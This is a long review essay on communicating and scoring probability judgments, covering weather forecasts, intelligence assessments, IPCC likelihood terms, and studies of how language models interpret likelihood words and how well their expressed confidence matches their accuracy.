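The widest evidence comes from *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2022), a review which concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that using them generally improves decisions. According to Mylne, the review identified 327 relevant studies, and nearly all of those that compared probabilities with single-value forecasts favoured probabilities. But the studies counted better decisions, greater trust or better understanding as benefits, and people can trust a forecast more and still make a poor decision with it.

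The review also recommends the dual format, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance) this evening". It doesn't settle whether "30%" or "3 in 10" is better, because many studies favour each. Readers still pay attention to the trend when a forecast gives a number, and the review reports that they worry more about a moderate risk if the forecaster has just raised it from low than if the forecaster has lowered it from high.

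The 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota, shows how single-value forecasts can leave people unaware of the range of possible outcomes. The National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) describes how the Weather Service issued two single numbers months ahead, an expected flood level and a lower one. Many people didn't realise that the river could rise much higher, and until a few days before the peak the forecasts were several feet too low. The city had prepared for the forecast level and suffered major damage, even though the actual level was within the expected range of error. The city engineer said that with proper notice the city could have protected itself to almost any level. It might have done so had it known the range, but extra defences cost money, and nobody can know how much officials would have spent to guard against a flood that was only possible.

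Different users also need to act at different probabilities, as the cost-loss model predicts. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) describe a survey of German emergency managers in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue*. About 30% said they would start preparing for a storm at a probability of 50%, and about 35% said 70%. A yes-or-no warning issued at either level would come too early or too late for many of them.

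Despite this evidence, the Weather Service often still uses words instead of numbers. Lenhardt and colleagues (2020), in *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?*, coded 8,900 tweets from its local forecast offices and found mostly likelihood words, with few numbers. Many of the words were vague and had no qualifier to show how large the chance was. In two public surveys, people agreed more about qualified phrases than unqualified ones, but their interpretations of both varied widely. An office can therefore publish a calibrated percentage on its website but describe the same weather on social media in words that lose much of the information.

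### Rain and rarer events

Good calibration on rain doesn't show that a forecaster can judge rare events. Fundel and colleagues report that the German weather service considers its probabilities reliable for events that happen on about one to ten days a year at a given place. For rarer events, its verification results are unstable.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of some disaster every day for 1,000 days, and the days are independent. The chance that the disaster never happens in that time is 37% if the forecasts are correct, and still 14% if the true daily chance is twice as high. Nearly three years without a disaster would be weak evidence about whether the forecaster had understated the risk by half. Combining records from many places helps less than one might expect, because one large storm can hit hundreds of weather stations at once.

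Small errors also matter more at the bottom of the scale. When the Philadelphia forecasters gave a chance of rain under 10% for 24–36 hours ahead, their average forecast was about 3%, and it rained 5% of the time. That gap of two percentage points hardly matters to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but in a forecast of a flood that could destroy a town, it would mean the danger was more than one and a half times the forecast.

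## The record of intelligence analysts and climate authors

Rain forecasters find out within a day or two whether it rained, but an intelligence analyst may wait a year to learn whether a government fell. Most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, as Mandel and Irwin point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). The main exception is a Canadian government unit.

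### A Canadian unit that kept score

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that a unit's 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Alan Barnes persuaded analysts in this unit to write phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both judged.

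The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. Resolution was 0.182 out of a possible 0.240, so the forecasts accounted for 76% of the uncertainty in the outcomes, compared with 39% for Philadelphia's rain forecasts 12–24 hours ahead. This doesn't mean that wars are easier to predict than rain, because the rain forecasters had to give a number for every period, while the analysts could choose what to forecast. Some of the analysts' forecasts look fairly safe, such as a 9-in-10 chance that intense distrust would stop a country and an armed group from becoming closer allies.

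The analysts were well calibrated, though less so than the rain forecasters. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 12.7 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes reduced the gap to 4.6 points by replacing each number with a more extreme one from the unit's own scale, so that 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%. But the correction also turned 90% into 100%, and the logarithmic penalty becomes infinite if even one event forecast at 100% doesn't happen. They also chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, and warn other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

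These analysts were most underconfident on hard questions, where people are usually most overconfident, and on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they must defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers. They regard underconfidence as less harmful than overconfidence, but that depends on how high a probability the reader needs before acting. Someone who should act only when the probability is above 12.5%, like the road manager in the earlier example, will act needlessly on a forecast of 25% if events given that forecast happen only 10% of the time.

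The 1,514 forecasts were only 39% of the 3,881 judgments that the researchers found in the unit's reports. A quarter of the judgments explained events instead of predicting them, and 15% were conditional, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely". Of the remaining forecasts, 16% used words such as "could", which the unit considered too vague to express as a probability. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear outcome. Leaving out the vague forecasts and those with unclear outcomes doesn't seem to have distorted the result much. Treating "could" and similar words as 50% raised the Brier score to 0.097, and giving partial credit for unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090.

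Mandel and Barnes's later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), translated the likelihood words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration and resolution, along with underconfidence. But the unit had removed the numbers from its finished reports, so policymakers saw only words. Mandel and Irwin report that accuracy suffers when readers interpret those words for themselves. The Canadian record is therefore good evidence about the analysts' judgment but not about what policymakers learned from the reports.

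### Less flattering records

The results were less impressive when Lehner and colleagues had readers assign probabilities to the forecasts in 14 published documents. Two of the documents were US National Intelligence Estimates, and the rest came from the private firms Stratfor and Jane's. The researchers could determine the outcomes of 187 of the 237 forecasts. The table compares their results with the Canadian and Philadelphia records. The Brier score for the 14 documents was calculated from its components.

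| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philadelphia rain, 12–24 hours ahead | 0.0003 | 0.058 | 0.147 | 0.09 |
| Canadian analysts' own numbers | 0.016 | 0.182 | 0.240 | 0.074 |
| 14 documents, readers' numbers | 0.018 | 0.066 | 0.237 | 0.19 |

Calibration was nearly the same as in Canada. Of the 51 events that readers thought the documents put at about 90%, 41 happened. Resolution was much worse. In the 2007 estimate on Iraq's stability, the probabilities readers inferred from the text averaged 62% for events that happened and 58% for those that didn't. Lehner and colleagues attribute this partly to authors leaving out obvious forecasts and preferring to describe what will probably happen. As a result, 61% of the forecasts were between 70 and 90%, a range too narrow to allow much resolution.

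Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* applied the same method to 41 US intelligence reports. They turned 99 forecasts from the reports into questions for a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where participants traded points instead of money. On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to the outcomes than the numbers readers inferred from the reports.

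Much of the reports' apparent disadvantage may come from readers having to infer probabilities from their wording. In the researchers' invented example, a report says that a country is "more at risk" of widespread violence, while the market question is whether a clash between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week. A reader has to guess what the report implies about a question it didn't address. Mandel's reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), points out that the readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were marginally more accurate than the market's. The probabilities they inferred from the reports also correlated strongly with their personal opinions, which suggests that those inferences weren't based on the text alone.

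*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), the largest study of security professionals, found severe overconfidence. In it, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made about 63,000 judgments. Most of the judgments were about checkable facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50%" to everything. The statements they rated as more probable were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

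Officials also misjudged probabilities when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and those they called a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The higher error rate for "almost certain" fits a wider tendency to overestimate the chance that a statement was true when the question contained it. For example, half the officials might be asked whether one militant group had killed more civilians than another, and the other half asked the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two groups' average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%.

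Friedman also gave some officials two minutes of reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. This is a large gain for two minutes, but they still scored worse than if they had always said 50%.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Canadian ones. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had a manager review each forecast, while the officials answered 30 to 40 questions on many subjects with little time to think. Friedman fairly describes the survey as a measure of intuition. Review and expertise probably account for much of the difference, but nobody has tested the same people under both conditions. The choice of questions may matter as much, since people will look more overconfident on questions they find difficult than on subjects they picked themselves.

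### What rounding costs

Analysts lose detail when they put a probability into words, but defenders of the practice say that detail was never meaningful. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this claim with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers answered questions about world politics from 2011 to 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a probability band and measured how much this worsened the Brier score on each question.

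They used the seven unequal bands of the current American scale, the seven equal bands of an earlier one, and two coarser schemes. One coarser scheme has three bands, for reports that give low, moderate or high confidence in place of a likelihood. The other has two bands, for phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that the analyst thinks something is more likely than not. The table gives the average loss. "Superforecasters" were the top 2% of participants each year.

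| | Brier score before rounding | American scale (7 bands) | 7 equal bands | 3 bands | 2 bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

The American scale reduces accuracy very little for most people. A loss of 0.7% on a score of 0.153 is about 0.001. A reader who hears 65% when the writer meant 80% loses about twenty times as much. The coarser schemes reduce accuracy substantially, especially for the best forecasters.

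The very large percentages for superforecasters can mislead because they are increases on scores that were often close to zero. Someone who gives a 99% chance to an event that happens scores 0.0001. Rounding to 97% raises the score ninefold, to 0.0009, but that is a difference of only 0.0008. The median loss for superforecasters on the American scale was only 1.7%. But small differences near 0% or 100% can matter to a decision. Rounding to seven equal bands turns a 1% chance into about 7%, so a raisin grower who should protect the crop only when the chance is above 3% would protect it unnecessarily.

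Rounding sometimes helped. Using seven equal bands slightly improved the median score for ordinary forecasters' most extreme predictions, because the bands pulled overconfident numbers back towards the middle. But it made superforecasters' extreme predictions much worse. A coarse scale therefore protects readers from some of the overconfidence of poor forecasters, but it also makes good forecasters less accurate.

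Forecasters lost more accuracy when their estimates were rounded if they had practised more, had received an hour of training in probability or had worked in teams. Once Friedman and colleagues controlled for forecasting skill, education, numeracy and style of thinking made no significant difference. This suggests that analysts, including those Kent called poets, don't need a mathematical temperament to give useful numbers.

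An analyst could reply that tournament questions are much tidier than real work. The organisers had to word every question so that judges could settle it, and participants made predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. Participants did not have to decide what to ask, judge whether a source was lying or estimate what might happen in ten years. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that the participants were volunteers who gave numbers throughout, so the study did not compare them with people using words. But they found similar losses at longer and shorter horizons within the tournament.

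The reply is a good reason not to apply these percentages directly to intelligence reports. If analysts can't distinguish 60% from 70% on a messy question, rounding will reduce their accuracy less than it reduced that of the tournament's forecasters. But the reply is a weaker defence of vague language, because analysts can state a clear probability even when the question is messy. The Canadian unit used nine numbers, including 0 and 100%, in its ordinary work and still achieved very good resolution.

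### Three cases

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to evaluate the plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to a 1979 history that Friedman and colleagues cite, the Joint Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, said they had expected people to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Writers still use the phrase. A Stratfor forecast for 2006 gave an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of joining the body that chooses the country's supreme leader, and Lehner and colleagues couldn't tell whether that meant 20, 50 or 80%.

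The Bay of Pigs case shows that a likelihood word can hide a serious disagreement from the person making the decision, but not that the word caused the invasion. Kennedy might have gone ahead even if he had been told the chance of success was 30%, and Gray expressed his regrets in 1977, long after the plan had failed. The failure doesn't confirm the 30% estimate either, since a plan with a 60% chance of success would also fail 40% of the time.

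In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave different numerical odds that Osama bin Laden was in the compound in Pakistan. In the account that Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, the CIA team leader said 95%, the agency's deputy director of intelligence said 60%, most people said about 80%, and a few went as low as 30 or 40%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range like this always implies a single number. If you draw a marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, and you can't tell which is which, your chance of drawing red is 60%. In the same way, a president who finds two estimates equally credible should act on their average.

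In an interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama's choice of 50/50 implicitly gave most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. But that choice didn't change the outcome, because Obama was willing to order the raid at 50%, and higher odds would only have strengthened the case for it.

Bin Laden was there, so the team leader's 95% has a Brier score of 0.0025 and Obama's 50% has one of 0.25. The team leader's lower score is better, but it is only weak evidence of better judgement. Finding bin Laden was 95% likely if the team leader's estimate was right and 50% likely if Obama's was, so the result favours the higher estimate by less than two to one. Telling good judgement from luck takes many such cases, and the search for bin Laden can't be repeated.

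In the third case, the trouble came from how the analysts expressed their confidence. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one, and that both remained plausible. "More likely" means only that the probability is above 50%, and "low confidence" means that the evidence is weak, so an estimate of 55% would fit the statement. A headline reporting that the CIA favours a laboratory leak is accurate but leaves out how little the agency was claiming. A reader could also wrongly take "low confidence" to mean that the CIA thinks a leak is improbable. A number would have prevented both errors, but it wouldn't have shown whether the CIA was right. The judgment may never be scored, because the origin may never be settled.

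### How far authors follow their scales

Analysts disagree about what confidence levels mean. The National Intelligence University paper on probability and confidence, which ODNI (2024) released in response to a freedom of information request, describes years of failed attempts to fix the problem. In 2007 Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels, so agencies wrote their own rules. All the rules emphasised the quality of the sources, and some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. In 2013, after senior readers had complained, a deputy director told analysts to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements, and the 2015 directive adopted this rule. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

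The paper also reports that most products seem to use "moderate" confidence by default. If so, the label is almost uninformative, like a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day. The paper considers replacing confidence levels altogether.

Analysts don't always use an official scale when they have one. Friedman and colleagues describe the agencies' January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, which explained fourteen likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments, relying on confidence levels instead. The CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader couldn't tell whether the agencies disagreed about the probability or only about the evidence.

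The former analyst who proposed a four-band scale in The Cipher Brief recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the official framework. This is one person's recollection, not a count. Analysts often give their judgments in an email or a phone call, without consulting a seven-band scale. They also write "likely" and "unlikely" very often, so many may comply with the scale by accident.

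Researchers have studied the IPCC's authors more systematically. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts contributing to the sixth round of reports. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so the 81% represents 13 people. But the pattern fits an earlier audit by Mach and colleagues, which found that the IPCC's working groups used confidence levels inconsistently.

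The experts also let confidence affect how they interpreted likelihood. The IPCC defines "likely" as 66–100% at every confidence level, but the experts gave wider probability ranges when a likelihood word came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". If the people who write the reports mix up the two scales, other readers probably will too.

Kause and colleagues cite interviews by Janzwood that help explain this. Some IPCC authors treat confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others think confidence describes how good a likelihood estimate is. For example, the IPCC stated in 2019 that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" decreased in every month of the year. On the first view, the authors believe there is at least a 90% chance that this is true. On the second, "very likely" may describe only the result of a particular analysis, not how much the authors trust it. Anyone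 checking the IPCC's accuracy would need to know which meaning was intended.

### Why so few forecasts get checked

Some of the obstacles are institutional. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010), Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found that many people in US intelligence resisted scientific measurement of accuracy and preferred critical reviews of past work. They argue that experts who rely only on such reviews often learn the wrong lessons. Secrecy also makes outside checking difficult, because the most important judgments are often classified. An agency can still score its own secret forecasts if it keeps records of them, as the Canadian unit did.

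Some judgments would be hard to score even if every agency wanted to score them. The IPCC considers it very unlikely that a major system of Atlantic currents will collapse this century under the scenarios it examined. Nobody can fully check this until 2100, and even then there will be only one outcome. A collapse would cast serious doubt on the judgment, but the absence of one would be almost as likely if the chance of collapse were 9% as if it were 2%.

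The words "under the scenarios" also make forecasts harder to score, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. For example, an analyst's forecast that a government will probably fall if it loses an election can't be checked if the government wins. Climate projections depend on future emissions in the same way. Scientists can partly get round this by putting the emissions that actually occurred into an old model and comparing its output with the observed temperatures, but intelligence analysts have no model of a government to rerun.

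A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose analysts warn of 100 attacks, each with a 70% chance of happening if nobody acts, and their probabilities are exactly right. If governments ignore the warnings, 70 attacks will take place. If governments act and stop half of those, only 35 will. Events the analysts rated at 70% will then have happened 35% of the time, which worsens their Brier score from 0.21 to 0.35 and makes them look grossly overconfident. An agency that rewarded analysts for good Brier scores would therefore favour those whose warnings were ignored.

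A warning can score badly because readers acted on it and prevented the event. Rain forecasters don't have this problem, because people's response to a forecast doesn't change whether it rains. The Canadian analysts probably had little of it, since Canada has limited influence over events in the Middle East and Africa. Where readers do have influence, an analyst can give one probability of the event if they act and another if they don't. Only the forecast for the course they choose can be scored, but a successful warning no longer lowers the analyst's score.

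## Tests of what likelihood words mean to language models

When a chatbot tells a user that a side effect is "unlikely", the user has to guess what probability the word stands for, as Kent's readers did. The language model that generates the chatbot's text will give a number for such a word if someone asks. Researchers need that number first to work out how often the model's "likely" answers should be right, although it doesn't show how often they are right.

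### Asking for a number

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models on eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral-7B to large commercial ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times per expression for the chance, from 0 to 100, that an event described that way would happen, and compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz collected in 1990.

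On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher numbers than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Models, like people, disagreed with one another more about "possible" than about any other word.

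The researchers acknowledge that the upward shift may partly reflect the age of the human figures. If "likely" and "unlikely" were mirror images, their averages would add up to 100. They add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for Mosteller and Youtz's participants, a gap of 11 points. In Kucharski's 2026 quiz they add up to about 92, which is 4 points below the models' total, or 2 points per word.

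Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model would give. The concern is reasonable for "possible", but for "likely" and "unlikely" the problem seems minor compared with how much people disagree with each other. A misreading of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, about an eighth of what the typical disagreement between two people adds for "likely". The shift was slightly larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the difference was too uncertain for the researchers to rely on.

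Asking for an explanation along with the number made most models' answers more consistent but didn't remove the upward shift. It also produced some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. GPT-OSS-20B, asked about "almost certain", answered 1% in one trial because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt. A model can therefore give a wrong number because it misread the question, even if it handles the word normally elsewhere.

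### From a number to a word and back

People use likelihood words in both directions, turning their own odds into words and other people's words into odds. Petridis and colleagues tested whether a model's two directions agree:

1. Choose a number from 0 to 100, say 43.
2. Ask the model for a word or short phrase that describes this probability.
3. In a separate query, ask the model what number that phrase represents.
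4. Take the difference between the two numbers. If the phrase comes back as 35, the error is 8 points.

The test used 30 starting numbers, five times each. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that returns only a few different numbers can't match every starting number. If a model returns k evenly spaced numbers, each covers a band 100/k points wide, and the average distance to the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, or 25/k. The table shows nine of the 19 models.

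| Model | Different numbers given back | Smallest possible average error | Actual average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

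A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25, so the last four did no better. They may not really be worse, though, because with only 30 starting numbers, the error from always answering 50 would typically vary by two or three points.

The researchers therefore randomly re-paired each model's returned numbers with its starting numbers 5,000 times, to see how often chance produced an error as small as the real one. For Mistral-7B this happened in about 10% of shuffles, so its returned numbers may have been unrelated to the starting ones. Llama3-8B's result was borderline. Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano made large errors but still preserved some information about the starting numbers.

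Models can fail either when choosing a phrase for a number or when turning the phrase back into a number. Gemma 4 8B often chose about three different phrases in five tries at the same number. GPT-5.4 nano chose phrases fairly consistently, so its errors came mainly from turning them back into numbers. Reversing the scale would cause large errors, since a 10% chance that became "very unlikely" and then 90% would be off by 80 points. Larger models also seem to make smaller errors. The average error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for nano, while the larger Gemma 4 model had an error of 7.6, well below that of the 8B model.

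A model can pass this test even if it uses likelihood words differently from people. If it described 80% as "unlikely" and then converted "unlikely" back to 80%, its error would be zero, but it would mislead users. The test also supplies the probability, whereas a model answering a real question has to estimate it.

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) gave models data instead of a probability, which made choosing a word harder. In one example, GPT-4 received the heights of 20 specimens and had to choose one of five phrases, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", for the chance that the next specimen would measure below 99. Twelve of the 20 heights were below 99, so "likely" fits. GPT-4 did much better than chance on such questions. It also scored nearly perfectly on a measure of whether it avoided weaker phrases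 as the probability rose, but largely because it chose the same phrase every time. Its scores dropped steeply on a measure that gave no credit for repeating a phrase.

### Words inside sentences

Tang and colleagues also put 17 phrases into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked models for the probability of the event. They compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*. Ballon gives the count as 13 of 17 in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an April 2026 article from the researchers' institute.

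In the preprint, GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely". The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Ballon reports that the models tended to treat "likely" and "probable" as stronger than people did, which matches the upward shift in Petridis and colleagues' results. The older GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than GPT-4 was.

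Language made a large difference to one phrase, "we doubt". Its median probability differed between English and Chinese versions of the same sentences by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 points for GPT-4. The translation may explain this, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

Asking a model for the probability of an event described as "likely" mixes the meaning of the word with the model's own estimate of the event. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by asking what a named speaker believed. For example, one question could say that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and ask how probable Maria thinks it is. Nobody can check how many pets the boss has, so there is little reason to answer with anything except the usual meaning of "likely". On such statements,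 seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than individual people typically did.

The results changed when the statements were about well-known facts. "It is likely that" should express the same confidence whether the statement after it is true or false, but the six best models gave numbers that averaged 7.0 points lower for false statements, a much bigger difference than people showed. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. Nearly all the models also showed a gap on 400 more statements from school science tests.

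Kent wanted "possible" to mean only "not ruled out". If that is all it means, one can choose a number only from what one already knows about the statement, which would explain the size of the gap for this word. It might also explain why the models in Petridis and colleagues' test averaged about 50% for "possible", since they had no statement to judge.

A model that confuses the speaker's confidence with its own knowledge can change the meaning of a message when rewriting it. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two imaginary studies whose conclusions were described as "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. The second headline is closer to the truth about vaccines, but it misreports how confident the scientists were. A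 policymaker who used a model to summarise an intelligence report could unknowingly get the model's assessment of the evidence instead of the analyst's.

It seems to be unknown whether newer models still do this. Petridis and colleagues tested more recent models but deliberately left out speakers and statements, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment on models of that generation.

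GPT-4 appears very humanlike in Belem and colleagues' study and less so in Tang and colleagues', partly because the two studies set different standards. In Belem and colleagues' study, GPT-4's averages were within about five points of the human averages for both checkable and uncheckable statements, closer than individual people usually came. Tang and colleagues tested whether the model's answers differed from the survey answers by more than chance would explain. A model that is ten points off on "probable" can fail that test, even though many individual people are also ten points off.

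The prompts also differed. Tang and colleagues asked what probability the model itself would give, and one of their longer sentences was about the moon landing being a hoax. A low number for "probably" in that sentence could reflect the low probability the model assigns to a hoax rather than an unusual meaning for the word.

### Working out a word's value from the answers

Researchers can also infer a number for a phrase from how often the answers containing it are correct. Duan, Liu and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) do this with a method called VOCAL in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They prompted models to answer test questions conversationally, using phrases from a list of uncertainty expressions, and marked each answer right or wrong.

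VOCAL gives every phrase an adjustable number between 0 and 1 and takes the average of an answer's phrases as its confidence. It then adjusts the numbers to make the logarithmic penalty as small as possible. Suppose "likely" is the only phrase in ten answers, of which six are correct. If its number is c, the total penalty is

−6 ln c − 4 ln(1 − c),

which is lowest when c is 0.6, the share of correct answers. When answers contain several phrases, the method has to work out how much each contributed. An extra penalty keeps the numbers for similar phrases close together, which helps with rare phrases. But VOCAL judges similarity by overlapping text, not meaning, so it could treat "likely" and "unlikely" as related.

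The table compares some of the fitted values with averages that Duan and colleagues compiled from studies of people. A dash means their lists have no value for that exact phrase.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5, science questions | GPT-3.5, medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretty sure | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% | 88% | – |
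| Very likely | 85% | 36% | – | – |
| Likely | 66% | 0% | – | 100% |
| I think | 63% | 71% | 72% | 91% |
| Not completely confident | – | – | 76% | 0% |

These values depend on how often GPT-4o's answers are right, so they don't show that it takes "likely" to mean "impossible". The officials in Friedman's study were wrong about 32% of their "almost certain" statements, but that doesn't mean they thought the phrase meant 68%. Similarly, a model could give 75% as the meaning of "likely" but use the word mostly on questions it gets wrong. The word-to-number tests and VOCAL would then both be right despite giving very different figures.

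However, the most extreme values are probably unreliable. Duan and colleagues fitted them to 300 questions per dataset, and their lists don't show how many answers contained each phrase. Even if "likely" answers were right 65% of the time, two of them would both be wrong about 12% of the time. Medical exam questions also often ask for the "most likely" cause, so a model may repeat the phrase without expressing doubt. The medical list also gives values of 100% for "choice" and "increased risk", which aren't likelihood phrases.

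The fitted numbers can still help sort answers. For GPT-4o on school mathematics, the human values were worse than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, scoring 0.41 where guessing would score 0.5. VOCAL raised the score to around 0.6, which is a clear improvement but still weak.

How often a model is right when it uses a given phrase may vary by subject. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, calculated how often each of seven models answered correctly when it used each phrase. These rates predicted accuracy on new questions from the same dataset with an average error of about 8 percentage points, but the error rose to 18 points on other datasets. The rates tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate overall, so "fairly certain" might deserve more trust on an easy test than on a hard one.

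Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found a similar problem using the consistency of models' answers rather than their correctness. They asked each model the same question repeatedly and measured its confidence by how rarely the new answers contradicted its original claim. For GPT-5, the confidence associated with a phrase was off by an average of 11 points on new questions from the same dataset and 26 points on other datasets.

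Most of the 13 models kept their phrases in roughly the same order across datasets. But this was often because Liu and Cohan also ranked claims with no likelihood phrase, and those claims kept a stable place in the order. Without those claims, the average correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

### Words in long answers

Tests of single words don't show how phrases combine. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a wrong answer to a question about the cause of a patient's anaemia. It used "fairly confident" for its diagnosis of a certain kind of anaemia and "most likely" for its claim that an immune reaction was the cause. On average, people take these phrases to mean 76% and 85%, and VOCAL's averaging rule would combine them into about 80%. But the explanation is right only if both claims are true. If 85% is the chance of that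 cause given the diagnosis, the chance of both is 0.76 × 0.85, or about 65%.

Liu and colleagues point out that sentence structure also affects how confident an answer sounds, and that confidence in long text can't be measured from the numerical values of individual phrases. A long answer might begin with "I'm not certain" and then make ten unhedged statements. The reader can't tell from the model's number for "not certain" whether the opening applies to all ten.

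Many answers contain no likelihood word. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested how models handle conflicts between what they have learned and a document they are given. A Qwen model's claims from its own knowledge were right 80% of the time with words such as "certainly", 42% with words such as "likely" and 28% with words such as "possibly". But 67% of its answers had no such word, and those were right 59% of the time.

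## Measurements of whether AI systems' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Because many answers contain no likelihood word, researchers usually have to measure a model's confidence another way, such as by examining its internal computations. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability of each option. This works less well for longer answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, averaged the probabilities of the words in a model's answers and got figures that were far too high, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, before writing it down. Researchers can also fit a simple formula, called a probe, to the numerical activity inside the network. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's success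 on mathematics and coding problems before it has generated a word.

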